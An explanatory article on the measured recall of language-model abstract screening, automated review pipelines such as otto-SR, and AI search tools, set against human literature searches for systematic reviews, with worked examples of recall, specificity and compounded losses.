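# How completely AI tools find the relevant literature: measured recall of language-model screening, automated reviews and deep-research agents

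## How a literature search works and how its completeness is measured

A systematic review examines existing studies to address one question. The reviewers write down in advance which kinds of study will count as evidence, then try to find every study that fits. According to *Chapter I* (Cumpston, Flemyng and colleagues) of the Cochrane Handbook, a standard manual for reviews of medical treatments, explicit methods fixed beforehand in a protocol help to keep bias out. An average review takes 67 weeks and costs about $141,000, according to figures cited in *Evaluating the accuracy and speed of eight deduplication tools* (Bateup, Fulbright and colleagues, 2026).

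Language models can now do parts of this work, and some companies offer products to do nearly all of it. Whether people can rely on these tools depends first on what share of the relevant studies they find, which information scientists call recall and medical researchers call sensitivity.

### From query to final list

Reviewers begin by searching MEDLINE (the American index of biomedical journals), Embase (its commercial European counterpart) and usually a few other bibliographic databases. They write a Boolean search, which combines keywords and subject headings with AND, OR and NOT. *Search strategy development* (Arber, Wood and Miller, 2024) describes the usual method. The searcher joins the synonyms for each concept with OR, then joins the groups with AND. A review of exercise as a treatment for depression might search for (depression OR depressive OR dysthymia) AND (exercise OR running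 OR yoga). This search would miss a trial whose record contains only "low mood" and "walking programme". Reviewers can broaden the search by adding synonyms or dropping a group, but this also retrieves more irrelevant records. Across 94 health reviews that Arber and colleagues cite, typically only about 3% of the retrieved records were relevant.

A search can miss studies that are in the database. Bramer, Giustini and Kramer (2016), in *Comparing the coverage, recall, and precision of searches for 120 systematic reviews*, traced 4,795 references included in the finished reviews. Embase and MEDLINE together contained 97.5% of them, but searches written by an experienced librarian retrieved only 81.6%. The queries therefore missed about 16% of the references, and another 2.5% were not in either database. In Google Scholar, the searches matched 72.8% of the references, but only 46.4% were among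 the first 1,000 results, which is the most the site shows for any search.

Searching more databases finds more of the relevant references but also gives reviewers more records to read. In a later set of 58 reviews, *Optimal database combinations for literature searches in systematic reviews* (Bramer, Rethlefsen and colleagues, 2017) found that Embase alone retrieved 85.9% of the references that any of the database searches had found. Adding MEDLINE, Web of Science and Google Scholar raised this to 98.3%, and raised the number of records to read for each relevant one from 57 to 73. These percentages exclude 84 of the reviews' 1,830 references, which came from outside the database searches. Including them lowers the 98.3% to about 94%.

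Databases overlap, so a search returns some articles several times, and the duplicates have to be deleted. Occasionally this also deletes an article that isn't a duplicate. Bateup and colleagues ran eight tools on 26,778 records from five Cochrane reviews, and the tools wrongly deleted between 2 and 22 unique records. In a set of 53,001 records from *The Automated Systematic Search Deduplicator (ASySD)*, a human reviewer wrongly deleted 125 unique records, compared with 35 for the software. Most records are irrelevant, so a review loses very few relevant studies at this stage.

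In the next stage, abstract screening, a reviewer decides from the title and abstract alone whether a record deserves a full reading. Cochrane (2022), the network behind the handbook, advises that two people do this independently, to reduce error. They then read the remaining articles in full and apply the criteria again. *Artificial Intelligence Tools for Automating Evidence Synthesis* (Harasgama, Pearce and colleagues, 2026) is a scoping review, which maps a field instead of answering one narrow question, but it followed the same stages. Searches of four databases found 11,226 records. Removing duplicates left 7,841, abstract screening left 342, and full-text screening left 208.

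Screeners lose studies at both steps, often because an abstract omits the detail that would have qualified the study. Other studies are lost because the team cannot obtain the report. Rethlefsen and Page (2022) explain in *PRISMA 2020 and PRISMA-S* that the standard flow diagram for reviews has a box for these reports, which may be unavailable because of a broken link or a journal that no library would lend.

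Citation chasing can recover some of these studies. Reviewers read the reference lists of articles they already know to be relevant (backward searching) and look up later articles that cite them (forward searching). Harasgama and colleagues added 14 articles through citation chasing and a web search, bringing their total to 222. The yield can be much larger. Hirt, Nordhausen and colleagues (2024), in *Guidance on terminology, application, and reporting of citation searching*, cite a review of a complex topic in which backward searching found 44% of the included studies, forward searching 7%, and the initial keyword searches 25%. In their own scoping review, database searches found 52%, backward searching 28%, and forward searching 12%.

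A review can miss a relevant study because no search retrieved it or because a screener wrongly rejected it, which is called a false exclusion. A second reader can check for false exclusions because each rejected record is kept on file with the decision. If no search retrieved a study, there is no record to check, and better screening cannot recover it.

### The measures

Researchers score a screener by comparing its decisions with a reference standard, usually the list of studies that a published review included. Each record is relevant and kept (a true positive, TP), relevant and rejected (a false negative, FN), irrelevant and kept (a false positive, FP) or irrelevant and rejected (a true negative, TN).

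Suppose a search returns 10,000 records, of which 100 are relevant, and a screener has a recall of 95% and a specificity of 90%. The screener keeps 95 of the relevant records and loses 5. It rejects 8,910 of the 9,900 irrelevant records and keeps the other 990 as false alarms. All the basic measures are calculated from these four counts and their total, N.

| Measure | Formula | In the example |
|---|---|---|
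| Recall: share of relevant records kept | TP / (TP + FN) | 95 / 100 = 95% |
| Specificity: share of irrelevant records rejected | TN / (TN + FP) | 8,910 / 9,900 = 90% |
| Precision: share of kept records that are relevant | TP / (TP + FP) | 95 / 1,085 = about 9% |
| Number needed to read: records read per relevant one | 1 / precision | about 11 |
| Work saved over sampling | (TN + FN) / N − (1 − recall) | 89.15% − 5% = about 84% |
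| Accuracy: share of all decisions that are correct | (TP + TN) / N | 9,005 / 10,000 = about 90% |

A screener can have a specificity of 90% and a precision of only 9%. This happens when relevant records are so rare that a 10% error rate on the irrelevant ones produces far more false positives than there are relevant records. If 1,000 of the 10,000 records were relevant, the same screener's precision would rise to 51% with no change in its error rates. Precision figures from different reviews are therefore hard to compare.

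Work saved over sampling is the share of records that nobody has to read, minus the 5% that a team could have skipped without a tool by leaving a random 5% of the pile unread and expecting to lose 5% of the relevant studies. At one minute per record, the rate that Swab (2026) uses for estimates, the screener in the example saves one reader about 149 hours of a 167-hour job, before the 5% is subtracted. *Open Source Software for Efficient and Transparent Reviews* (2020), which introduced the screening program ASReview, reports an average of 83% work saved at 95% recall in simulations. One of its test reviews had 104 relevant records among 8,911, close to the proportions in the example.

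This measure also depends on the share of records that are relevant. A perfect tool at 95% recall can score about 0.9 when 5% of the records are relevant, but less than 0.5 when half of them are (*Automation of Citation Screening for Systematic Literature Reviews using Neural Networks*, 2022). Some researchers therefore prefer a normalised version, which equals the specificity at the chosen recall (*Horizon Scans can be accelerated using novel information retrieval and artificial intelligence*, 2025).

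Accuracy is a poor measure of completeness. A program that rejects all 10,000 records scores 99%, because 9,900 of its decisions are correct, yet it finds none of the 100 relevant studies. The screener that finds 95 of them scores only 90%. Combined error rates have the same defect because they add wrong inclusions to wrong exclusions. *Generative artificial intelligence use in evidence synthesis* (Clark, Barton and colleagues, 2025) gives a combined error rate of 8% to 71% for abstract screening. Recall cannot be calculated from that figure, but the paper also reports the two kinds of error separately.

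Measured recall also depends on which list of relevant articles a tool is scored against. *Outcome-based Evaluation of Systematic Review Automation* (2023) observes that tests have often used the decisions made at the abstract stage as the truth, instead of the later full-text decisions. In the funnel of Harasgama and colleagues, that would mean scoring against 342 articles instead of 208. A screener that kept 200 of the 208, and 90 of the 134 that reviewers later excluded, would have a recall of 96% on the shorter list and 85% on the longer one. Recall also depends on whether the list counts studies or reports. One trial may yield two articles, and a tool that finds only one of them has found the study but only half of its reports. The people who compile the list also make errors, so a tool can be marked wrong for finding a relevant study that they overlooked.

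### Losses multiply

Suppose a field has 100 relevant studies. The search retrieves 90% of them, abstract screening keeps 97% of those, and full-text screening keeps 95% of the remainder. That leaves 0.90 × 0.97 × 0.95 = 0.829, or about 83 studies, even though each stage keeps at least 90% of the relevant studies that reach it. To reach 95% overall, three stages with equal recall would each need about 98.3%. Citation chasing can recover some of the 17 lost studies. If it finds 8, the review ends with 91.

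Multiplying the recall of each stage gives the overall recall only if each percentage refers to the studies that reached that stage. Swab re-ran single-database searches for ten completed reviews and found that the original searches retrieved between 14% and 96% of the articles in the final review. The 14% came from a review of reproductive coercion, where the MEDLINE search retrieved 4 of 28 articles. In simulated screening, ASReview then found all four, so its recall was 100% of the articles it received but 14% of those in the review. The original team had also searched other databases, so the review itself was not affected. A reported recall of 97% for an abstract screener therefore covers only the screening stage and does not include articles the search missed.

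### What a short list can prove

Many reviews include only one or two dozen studies, and a perfect score on so few can overstate a tool's true recall. A tool with a true recall of 83% would still find all 20 of 20 relevant studies about once in forty tries, since 0.83 to the 20th power is about 0.024. The two-sided 95% confidence interval for 20 out of 20 therefore runs from about 83% to 100%. To raise the lower end to 95%, the tool would have to find 72 out of 72.

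Imperfect scores are even less precise. In the 2017 study by Bramer and colleagues, the traditional databases missed two of one review's 11 references, a recall of 82% with a confidence interval of roughly 48% to 98%. Researchers commonly aim for 95% recall because, as Swab explains, human screeners have an error rate of about 5%. On a list of 11, missing one reference lowers recall to 91%, so a tool must find all 11 to meet that target.

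Pooling many reviews narrows the confidence interval around recall but can hide individual reviews in which the search missed many references. The four-database combination that retrieved 98.3% of references overall retrieved only 78.9% in its worst review. Someone relying on a single search has reason to care more about the lower figure.

### The tools under test

Abstract screening has received the most attention, with 137 of the 222 papers that Harasgama and colleagues collected dealing with this stage and 42 with searching. Usually, a language model reads the review's criteria and a record, then answers "include" or "exclude". Older programs such as ASReview learn from a reviewer's first decisions and move the records most likely to be relevant to the top of the list. *Assessing the Ability of ChatGPT to Screen Articles for Systematic Reviews* (2023) is an early test of screening with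 a language model. On one set of 1,089 papers, GPT-3.5 saved the equivalent of reading 701 papers, or 11.7 hours.

Other language models write the Boolean query, which the database then runs. These queries can miss studies before anyone has screened a record, and JBI, an organisation that publishes guidance for reviewers, cites a 2023 finding that ChatGPT's queries had lower recall and higher precision. AI search assistants such as Elicit, Consensus and Undermind take a plain-language question instead of a query and return a list of papers. They typically use semantic search, which ranks documents by how close their meaning is to the question and returns the top of the ranking. Google Scholar's problem is worse here, because a relevant paper at rank 300 is lost if the list stops at 100.

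An automated pipeline carries out several stages of a review in sequence with little human work, so its final recall reflects the compounded losses from those stages. A deep-research agent is a language model that plans and runs many searches on its own and writes a report with sources. A reader who has only the report cannot tell whether the searches missed a study or the agent found it and left it out.

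Some researchers hold that these tools already match people, especially at screening. Others think they miss too much to replace an expert search. They can cite Clark and colleagues, who found three studies, up to January 2025, in which generative AI searches missed 68% to 96% of the relevant studies that people had found. A third group questions whether human searches are complete enough to serve as the standard. Bramer and colleagues estimated in 2017 that 60% of published systematic reviews retrieve less than 95% of the available relevant references. If that estimate is roughly right, some of the tools' apparent errors are relevant studies that the human searches missed.

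## The case that language models screen abstracts as completely as people

The claim that language models already match people is best supported for abstract screening. People miss some relevant studies too, so a model can match them without keeping every one. *High-performance automated abstract screening with large language model ensembles* (Sanghera, Thirunavukarasu and colleagues, 2024) cites a randomised trial in which a single reviewer kept 87% of the relevant studies and two reviewers together kept 97%. By that measure, a model matches one reviewer at about 87% recall and the pair that Cochrane recommends at 97%.

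### How a model screens an abstract

A program sends the model one prompt per record, containing the review's eligibility criteria and the record's title and abstract. In *Optimal large language models to screen citations for systematic reviews*, Oami, Okada and Nakada (2025) screened records for a Japanese sepsis guideline. They asked for randomised trials that compared balanced crystalloids, a type of intravenous fluid, with ordinary saline in adults with a suspected or confirmed infection. The model had to answer only "include" or "exclude". Unlike ASReview, this method doesn't require anyone to label example records first. Automated pipelines such as otto-SR screen similarly.

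Abstracts often leave out details needed to judge whether a trial meets the criteria, so a model that keeps only records shown to meet every criterion will reject relevant trials. Researchers therefore tell the model to keep doubtful records. In *Artificial intelligence-driven study selection in systematic reviews of randomized controlled trials*, Looareesuwan, Ponthongmak and colleagues (2026) had the model check the population, the treatment and its comparison, the outcome and the study design in turn, and reject a record only if the abstract explicitly contradicted one of them. An abstract that doesn't give the patients' ages would therefore pass an "adults only" criterion. In *Artificial Intelligence for Evidence Synthesis of Emerging Biologics to Improve Skeletal Health*, a review of treatments for brittle bone disease, the researchers let GPT-4o answer "maybe" and kept those records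 too. The model kept all 13 studies that people finally selected, but over-included 96 others.

Other teams ask models for a score. Sciurti, Migliara and colleagues (2025), in *Compact large language models for title and abstract screening in systematic reviews*, had models rate each record from 0 to 100 and tried cut-offs of 25, 50 and 75 for keeping it. Lowering the cut-off raises recall but leaves reviewers more irrelevant abstracts to read. Prompt wording can have the same effect as a lower cut-off. Sanghera and colleagues found that models kept more records when prompts pressed them more strongly to include records.

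Looareesuwan and colleagues cite earlier studies of the first models in which recall ranged from 25% to 100% with prompts built on similar criteria.

### Combining models

Many researchers run two models and keep a record if either one includes it. The pair then loses a relevant study only when both models reject it, but it also removes an irrelevant record only when both reject it:

Combined recall = 1 − (share of relevant records that both models reject)

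Combined specificity = share of irrelevant records that both models reject

The earlier pile of 10,000 records contains 100 relevant ones. If each model has 90% recall and 90% specificity, and their errors are independent, both models reject 0.10 × 0.10 = 1% of the relevant records, so recall rises to 99%. Both reject 0.90 × 0.90 = 81% of the irrelevant records, so the number of irrelevant records kept rises from 990 to 1,881.

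In practice, models often make the same mistakes. If an abstract never mentions that a trial was randomised, two models may both reject it. Suppose each model misses 10 of 100 relevant studies, and 6 of those are the same. Together they keep 94 studies, instead of the 99 expected if their errors were independent. If both miss exactly the same 10, using the second model recovers no more studies.

In *Has LLM Screening Performance Stalled in Software Engineering Systematic Reviews?*, Huotala, Kuutila and Mäntylä (2026) measured how often different models reach the same decision. Average agreement was 0.830, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. The researchers point out that this could mean the models are reliable or that they share errors, which is plausible because the models share much of their training data.

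Running the same model twice can add few eligible records, because both runs miss many of the same ones. Figalová, Huestegge and Böckler-Raettig (2026), in *Evaluating human and LLM screening workflows in a conceptually complex scoping review*, ran GPT-5.4 twice on the same records with the same instructions. Each run kept roughly 261 of 316 eligible records, and 29 were kept by only one run, so together the runs kept about 275, or 87%. If their errors had been independent, they would have kept about 97%.

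Models from different companies may miss fewer of the same studies. *Dual-Model LLM Ensemble via Web Chat Interfaces Reaches Near-Perfect Sensitivity* tested GPT-5 Thinking and Gemini 2.5 Pro, both released in 2025, as a pair on 736 abstracts from 16 Cochrane reviews. The reviews had included 330 of the studies. Gemini alone had a recall of 94.5% to 98.2%, depending on the run. The pair reached 99.7%, missing one of the 330 included studies. The pair's specificity was 49.3%, compared with 62.3% to 67.0% for GPT-5 alone.

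A team can set a stricter rule for combining decisions, such as requiring a majority of three models or agreement between both members of a pair. Requiring both members to agree improves precision but loses any study that either one wrongly rejects.

### Twenty-three Cochrane reviews

Sanghera and colleagues compared models directly with people, and published their final results in 2025 in the *Journal of the American Medical Informatics Association*. They repeated the searches from all 23 reviews in one 2023 issue of the Cochrane Library and excluded records without abstracts, which left 119,695 records. The six models were GPT-4o, GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-3.5 Turbo, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama 3 70B, all of which are now more than two years old. The reference standard was the list of studies that each review finally included.

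The first test used 800 records, made up of every included study and 23 randomly chosen irrelevant records from each review. That implies about 271 relevant records, or a third of the sample. Three researchers who were not experts in the reviews' subjects screened the same records using the original criteria, and the best had a recall of 0.775. Sanghera and colleagues report a recall of 1.000 for the best model, GPT-3.5 Turbo with a prompt that leaned heavily towards inclusion. A different model had the best precision, at 0.927 compared with 0.911 for the best human.

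The gap in recall makes the models look better than they were. A recall of 0.775 is well below the 87% that single reviewers achieved in the randomised trial, perhaps because these three did not know the subjects. GPT-3.5 also kept most of the records. When the researchers paired it with ten other combinations of model and prompt, every pair had a precision of 0.458, which suggests that GPT-3.5 had already kept every record the others kept. At full recall, that precision means keeping about 592 of the 800 records, including some 321 of the 529 irrelevant ones, which gives a specificity of only about 39%.

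Sanghera and colleagues then ran five of the models, each with one chosen prompt, on the full 119,695 records. Recall ranged from 0.756 to 1.000, so some models did no better than the human screeners had on the small sample. Precision fell to between 0.004 and 0.096, as expected when the share of relevant records drops from a third to about 0.2%.

Combinations of models reduced the number of records left to read by between 37.55% and 99.11%. The combination with the largest reduction almost certainly missed some relevant studies. It left about 1,065 records. If those had included all 271 relevant studies, its precision would have been about 25%, but no combination exceeded 14.5% on the full set.

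Models tended to miss more studies on the reviews where people also missed more, although the models' recall accounted for only about 20% of the variation in the humans' recall. Some of the difficulty may therefore come from how clearly a review states its criteria.

### Tests on other reviews and tasks

Oami and colleagues tested four models from 2024 on five questions from the sepsis guideline. The searches returned 16,669 records, of which the reviewers ultimately included 41. GPT-4o had a pooled recall of 0.85 with a specificity of 0.97, and Llama 3.3 70B had 0.88 with 0.93. Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3.5 Sonnet both had a recall of 0.94, with specificities of 0.85 and 0.80.

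The pooled figures slightly understate the measured recall of Gemini and Claude, which each kept all 41 studies. The 0.94 probably arises because the usual pooling method counts a perfect score on four or eight studies as slightly less than perfect. But 41 studies is a small sample, and keeping all of them is compatible with a true recall as low as 91%.

Even small models can screen well. Sciurti and colleagues tested three models from 2024, GPT-4o mini, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B, on three reviews with 30,566 records and 80 included studies. The Llama and Gemma models ran on an ordinary workstation. When the researchers kept every record that at least two of the three models kept, they retained all 80 studies at each of the three cut-offs. With all 80 retained, the lower end of the confidence interval for recall is just above 95%. At a cut-off of 75, specificity ranged from 86.5% to 96.1%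 across the reviews. GPT-4o mini screened the largest review, with 21,116 records, in about 42 minutes, and no review cost more than $2.

A model can also replace part of the database search. Reviewers looking for randomised trials usually add a standard Cochrane filter, a long list of search terms such as "random*" that excludes other kinds of study. Tran, Grana Possamai and colleagues (2025), in *Using large language models to directly screen electronic databases*, took the 6,377 PubMed records from September 2024 that matched the word "diabetes". Two people read the abstracts independently and identified 210 reports of randomised trials.

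The Cochrane filter kept 209 of the 210 randomised trials, a recall of 99.5%, with a specificity of 67.8%. It missed one trial whose authors had written only the abbreviation "RCT". GPT-4o-mini read every abstract and kept all 210, with a specificity of 85.9%, which left people with 1,080 records to check instead of 2,197. At about $0.0005 per abstract, reading all 179,000 PubMed records from that month would have cost about $91. But Tran and colleagues acknowledge that recognising a randomised trial is a fairly simple task, and their result does not show that a model could identify the right patients or treatments equally well.

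### The price of high recall

One objection is that a model can achieve high recall by keeping nearly every record. On a review of antibiotic resistance, for example, Llama 3.1 8B kept 99.7% of the records that human screeners had kept, but it rejected only about 12.7% of the others. GPT-3.5's perfect recall on the Cochrane sample has a similar explanation. A recall figure therefore means little without the specificity or the amount of reading saved.

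Looareesuwan and colleagues give the best answer to the objection. They prompted the models to keep any doubtful record. Across five reviews, Gemini 2.0 Flash kept 179 of 181 eligible studies (98.9% recall) and still rejected 9,993 of 10,638 irrelevant records (93.9% specificity). Its recall was 100% in four reviews and 90.5% in the fifth. Screening this way cut reading by 65% to 97%.

The models had some help in those reviews. All five reviews came from one department, the project leaders adjusted the prompts for each review using five example studies, and the test left out records whose full text the team could not obtain. The instruction to keep doubtful records also worked better for some models than for others. Qwen 2.5 kept only 148 of the 181 studies (82%).

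The table gives the screening results so far and the year each model came out. Unless noted otherwise, the reference standard is the list of studies included after full-text reading.

| Model | Test | Recall | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo (2024 version) | 800 Cochrane records, Sanghera and colleagues | 100% | about 39% |
| GPT-4o (2024) | Five sepsis questions, Oami and colleagues | 85% | 97% |
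| Llama 3.3 70B (2024) | Same | 88% | 93% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro (2024) | Same | 94% | 85% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (2024) | Same | 94% | 80% |
| Majority of three compact models (2024), cut-off 75 | Three reviews, Sciurti and colleagues | 100% | 86.5–96.1% |
| GPT-4o-mini (2024) | Trials in PubMed, judged from abstracts, Tran and colleagues | 100% | 85.9% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash (2025) | Five reviews, Looareesuwan and colleagues | 98.9% | 93.9% |
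| GPT-5 Thinking or Gemini 2.5 Pro (2025) | 16 Cochrane reviews, *Dual-Model LLM Ensemble* | 99.7% | 49.3% |

At one minute each, a person would need about 167 hours to read all 10,000 records. A specificity of 93.9% would reduce that to about 12 hours, 80% to about 35, and 49.3% to about 85. So even the GPT-5 and Gemini pair would save about half the work. People can also correct a wrong inclusion when they read the record, but nobody may look at a wrong exclusion again. That is why defenders of these tools accept low specificity more readily than low recall.

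### Newer tests in 2026

Some tests from 2026 strengthen the case, while others found much lower recall, even with newer models. In *SciLitBench*, Zabaleta and Lin (2026) tested 22 open-weight models, which anyone can download, on a review of research about automating reviews. They kept a record if it received three votes from a group of five strong configurations or four votes from a group of ten that favoured recall. On the test sample, this gave a recall of 1.000 and a precision of 0.275, with about 90% less reading. At a recall of 0.98, precision was 0.411 and the reduction in reading was 93.7%; at 0.95, they were 0.450 and 94.3%.

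The perfect score is a best case, because Zabaleta and Lin chose that voting rule for its perfect recall on the same sample. The sample contained at most 52 relevant papers. They then applied the rule to 40,981 further records. People confirmed 1,767 relevant papers among those it kept and found 2 more in a random sample of 500 from the 36,816 it rejected. At that rate, the rule missed about 147 relevant papers, and its recall was about 92%. Because this estimate rests on only two missed papers, the true figure could be from about 77% to 99%.

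Two strong models did much worse in *Efficacy of Large Language Models for Screening of Systematic Reviews on Periprosthetic Joint Infection* (Shin, Hong and colleagues, 2026). On 165 records from a review about preventing infection after joint replacement, GPT-5 Pro had a recall of 57.7% and a specificity of 99%, and Gemini 2.5 Pro had a recall of 46.1% and a specificity of 96.1%. GPT-5 had an average recall of 90.4% and a specificity of 80.6%. The reference standard was the 26 records that people had kept at the abstract stage, of which the review finally included only 15. Gemini kept about 12 of the 26, so it must have lost at least three of those 15. In *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning for Emergency Department Overcrowding*, another 2026 review, Llama 4 Scout had a recall of 80%, and the reviewers decided not to let it exclude records unaided.

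Newer models screen software engineering papers only slightly better than older ones. Huotala and colleagues tested eight newer models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on 1,726 records from 24 reviews. The average correlation with the original reviewers' decisions was 0.365, compared with 0.347 for seven older models. Two of the newer models also screened the full set of 34,528 records. DeepSeek V4 Pro had a recall of 47% and a specificity of roughly 93%, and Qwen 3.6 Plus had a recall of 52% and a specificity of roughly 91%. Recall improved only slightly when the researchers clarified some reviews' criteria and removed those that can rarely be checked from an abstract, such as the year or place of publication.

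These low scores are a reason not to let a model exclude records alone, but they do not show that a person would have done better, because the reference standard was the original reviewers' own decisions and no new people screened the records. Figalová and colleagues compared people with models directly, on a review of how people interpret one another's gaze. Screeners could not rely on keywords, because they had to judge what each study's authors meant by gaze. One experienced reviewer, a team of four trained students and the two GPT-5.4 runs each screened 1,131 records. All four screenings had a recall between 82.3% and 82.9% and kept between 42.2% and 45.0% of the records. Gemini 3.1 Pro reached a recall of 83.9% but kept 56.7% of the records.

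The true recall of all the screeners may be lower. The researchers read a full text only if the reviewer, the students, the first GPT-5.4 run or an earlier Gemini model had kept the record, so an eligible study that all four rejected would not appear in the reference standard. GPT-5.4 did as well as the human screeners when it received the records in files of about 100, but its recall was 66.8% when it received all 1,131 at once.

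## The case that automated pipelines can match or extend a published review

Some developers say their software can carry out most other stages of a review as well as abstract screening. They claim it can repeat a published review and arrive at nearly the same list of studies, and even find eligible studies that the review missed. Either ability would be useful, because many reviews go out of date. Elicit, a company that sells an AI search assistant and a systematic review tool, cites a count of 8,477 reviews published between 2003 and 2024, of which 64.3% had never been updated. For the rest, the median interval between updates was 57.2 months.

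### How otto-SR works

The main evidence comes from otto-SR, an automated pipeline that Christian Cao of the University of Toronto and colleagues describe in *Automation of Systematic Reviews with Large Language Models*. They posted the paper as a preprint in June 2025 and later revised it.

The project's web page, *Automating Systematic Reviews with Large Language Models*, describes the stages. A user uploads a citation file in a format that databases and reference managers can export. Gemini 2.0 Flash converts the article PDFs into structured text. GPT-4.1 screens the abstracts and then the full texts, and o3-mini-high extracts data from the remaining studies. All three models came out in the first half of 2025, so stronger ones are now available for every stage.

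Cao and colleagues tested the last stage on 4,495 data points from 495 studies. The pipeline extracted 93.1% of them correctly, compared with 79.7% for graduate-level human researchers. They also tested how well it judged risk of bias, which is how far flaws in a study's methods could have distorted its results. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, it scored 0.98 with the standard checklist for randomised trials, 0.95 with one for observational studies and 0.74 with one for studies of diagnostic tests. These scores don't affect recall, but a pipeline that finds a study and copies its results wrongly will produce a wrong meta-analysis (a statistical pooling of the studies' results).

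### Screening against graduate-level researchers

Cao and colleagues tested screening on 32,357 citations from five reviews, using the original reviewers' decisions after full-text screening as the reference standard. The pipeline had a recall of 96.7% and a specificity of 97.9%, compared with 81.7% and 98.1% for the human researchers.

At these rates, the pipeline would miss about 3 of every 100 relevant studies, and human screeners would miss about 18. The pipeline would wrongly keep about 680 of the irrelevant citations, compared with about 615 for the human screeners, so it did not find more relevant studies by keeping nearly everything, as GPT-3.5 did on the Cochrane sample.

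The human score is surprisingly low, below that of single reviewers in the randomised trial of abstract screening. Cao's comparison may have been harder because the reference standard came from full-text decisions. If people keep 90% of the relevant studies at the abstract stage and 91% of those at the full-text stage, they end up with 82%. The researchers were also repeating reviews designed by other people, whose judgement was the reference standard.

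Elicit uses a very different human benchmark for its own product. It reports 98% recall and 69% specificity for two human reviewers on abstracts, but doesn't name the study behind these figures.

| Screener | Recall | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| One reviewer, randomised trial | 87% | – |
| Two reviewers, randomised trial | 97% | – |
| Graduate-level researchers, Cao and colleagues | 81.7% | 98.1% |
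| Two reviewers, as cited by Elicit | 98% | 69% |
| otto-SR | 96.7% | 97.9% |
| Elicit, abstracts only | 97% | 93% |

In recall, otto-SR is 15 percentage points ahead of its own human comparison group, about level with the pairs in the randomised trial, and slightly behind the pair in Elicit's benchmark. Cao called the performance "superhuman" when he presented the results under the same title at a conference in May 2026, but that description depends on the comparison group's recall of 81.7%. The safer reading is that otto-SR's recall was about as high as that of a good pair of reviewers, and that it kept far fewer irrelevant records than the pair in Elicit's benchmark, who kept almost a third of them.

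Outsiders have not been able to repeat the test with the tool itself. According to UBC Wiki's *Otto-SR*, a page for health librarians, the developers had not released it publicly as of 2026. The librarian who wrote the page had spoken to the developers but had no access to the tool in July 2025, and declined to assess it. *meta-pipe* (2026), which introduces a competing open-source pipeline, points out that otto-SR's evaluation used a language model as a judge and that its developers did not report costs. But it acknowledges that otto-SR has results showing its pipeline works, whereas meta-pipe is so far only a design that could work.

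### Repeating twelve Cochrane reviews

Cao and colleagues then ran the pipeline on all 12 reviews from one issue of the Cochrane Library, with 146,276 citations. It found 114 eligible studies, compared with 64 in the original reviews, and wrongly excluded a median of 0 per review (interquartile range 0 to 0.25).

A review can only lose a whole number of studies, so an upper quartile of 0.25 across 12 reviews means, by the usual method of calculation, that nine reviews lost none and three lost at least one. The pipeline therefore wrongly excluded at least three studies. If all three were among the original 64, its recall of those was at most about 95%. Its recall of all the eligible studies now known, at least 117, was at most about 97%. Both figures are close to the result of the five-review test, but a median cannot show whether one of the three reviews lost many more.

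Two people checked every discrepancy between the pipeline and the original reviews. The figure of 114 depends on this check, because a screener can always add studies by including ones that don't qualify. If the pipeline's specificity was again 97.9%, it would have wrongly kept about 3,000 of the 146,276 citations, or some 250 per review, and the checkers would have rejected far more of its additions than they confirmed. The 114 studies are therefore best credited to both the language model that proposed them and the people who verified them.

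Because only the discrepancies were checked, nobody looked again at any eligible study that both the original authors and the pipeline had rejected. Cao and colleagues specify blinded adjudication for the data-extraction and risk-of-bias standards, but their abstract does not mention blinding for the discrepancies in the Cochrane re-run. A checker who knew which studies the pipeline had added might have judged a borderline one differently.

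When the researchers repeated the meta-analyses with the new lists and verified data, two reviews gained a statistically significant result and one lost its significant result. Adding studies usually makes an estimate more precise, which can make an inconclusive result significant, but it can also move the estimate towards no effect. Correcting the data could also have either effect, so better recall may not explain all three changes.

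The first version of the paper also stressed speed, equating the two-day re-run with about 12 work-years of traditional reviewing. *Why can't Epidemiology be automated (yet)?* (2025) notes that this assumes one year per review. The comparison overstates the time saved, because the pipeline started from finished reviews, with their questions and eligibility criteria already settled. The revised abstract no longer mentions the two days or the 12 work-years.

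### Where the extra studies came from

A pipeline could include more studies than the original review because it searched better, screened better, or searched later. Only a better search would show that language models can replace an expert searcher.

The available descriptions suggest that better searching does not explain the result. Cao and colleagues set out to automate three tasks: screening, data extraction and risk-of-bias assessment. otto-SR's web page describes a workflow "from initial search to analysis", but the first step it explains is the upload of citations, and it names no model that writes queries. People most likely ran the searches, probably by repeating the Cochrane reviews' own search strategies up to a more recent date, since the aim was to "reproduce and update" the reviews. If so, the pipeline benefited from expert Boolean searches and missed any study those searches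 could not retrieve. The re-run would then be strong evidence about screening but no evidence about searching.

A trial published after the original search is new evidence, so its absence from the original review is not an error. The totals of 114 and 64 do not separate these trials from older ones that the review missed.

The first version of the abstract, which the library news site infoDOCKET reprinted in June 2025, reported a median of 2.0 eligible studies per review "likely missed by the original authors", with an interquartile range of 1 to 6.5. For 12 whole numbers to fit those figures, they must add up to at least 39 (0, 0, 1, 1, 1, 2, 2, 2, 6, 8, 8 and 8). So the researchers must have put at least 39 of the roughly 50 extra studies in this category.

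If "missed" meant that the study was already available when the reviewers searched, most of the extra studies were real omissions, and the original reviews had found no more than about 62% of the eligible studies then available (64 of 103), which would be surprisingly low for Cochrane reviews. But the category may also have included studies published later, in which case the number of real omissions could be much smaller. The revised abstract drops the phrase and gives only the two totals. The revised version also compares the pipeline with each review's primary analysis. If the 64 counts only the studies pooled there, the reviewers may have known about some of the "extra" studies but been unable to use them for that outcome.

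On this evidence, otto-SR can update a review well when it receives the citations and people check its additions. It probably also corrected some screening errors in the original reviews, but nobody can reliably count them from the published totals.

### A test on 888 Cochrane reviews

A larger test, *Evaluating AI-Assisted Systematic Literature Review*, does include searching. Tang, Cappelleri and colleagues presented it in November 2026 at the European conference of ISPOR, a professional society for health economics. Four of the eight authors work for the drug company Pfizer and four for Elicit. They call the product only "an AI tool" in their abstract, but it is almost certainly Elicit, because the results at every stage match the figures that Elicit publishes for its own product.

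One test used the title of each of 888 Cochrane reviews as a semantic search query, then counted how many of that review's included studies came back. Mean recall was 95.0%, and most reviews reached 100%. The score covered 7,532 studies, or about 8.5 per review.

This percentage is strikingly high for such a simple query, and well above the 81.6% that the librarian's searches retrieved in the 2016 study by Bramer and colleagues. The two percentages are not directly comparable, however, because the studies counted different things and allowed different numbers of results.

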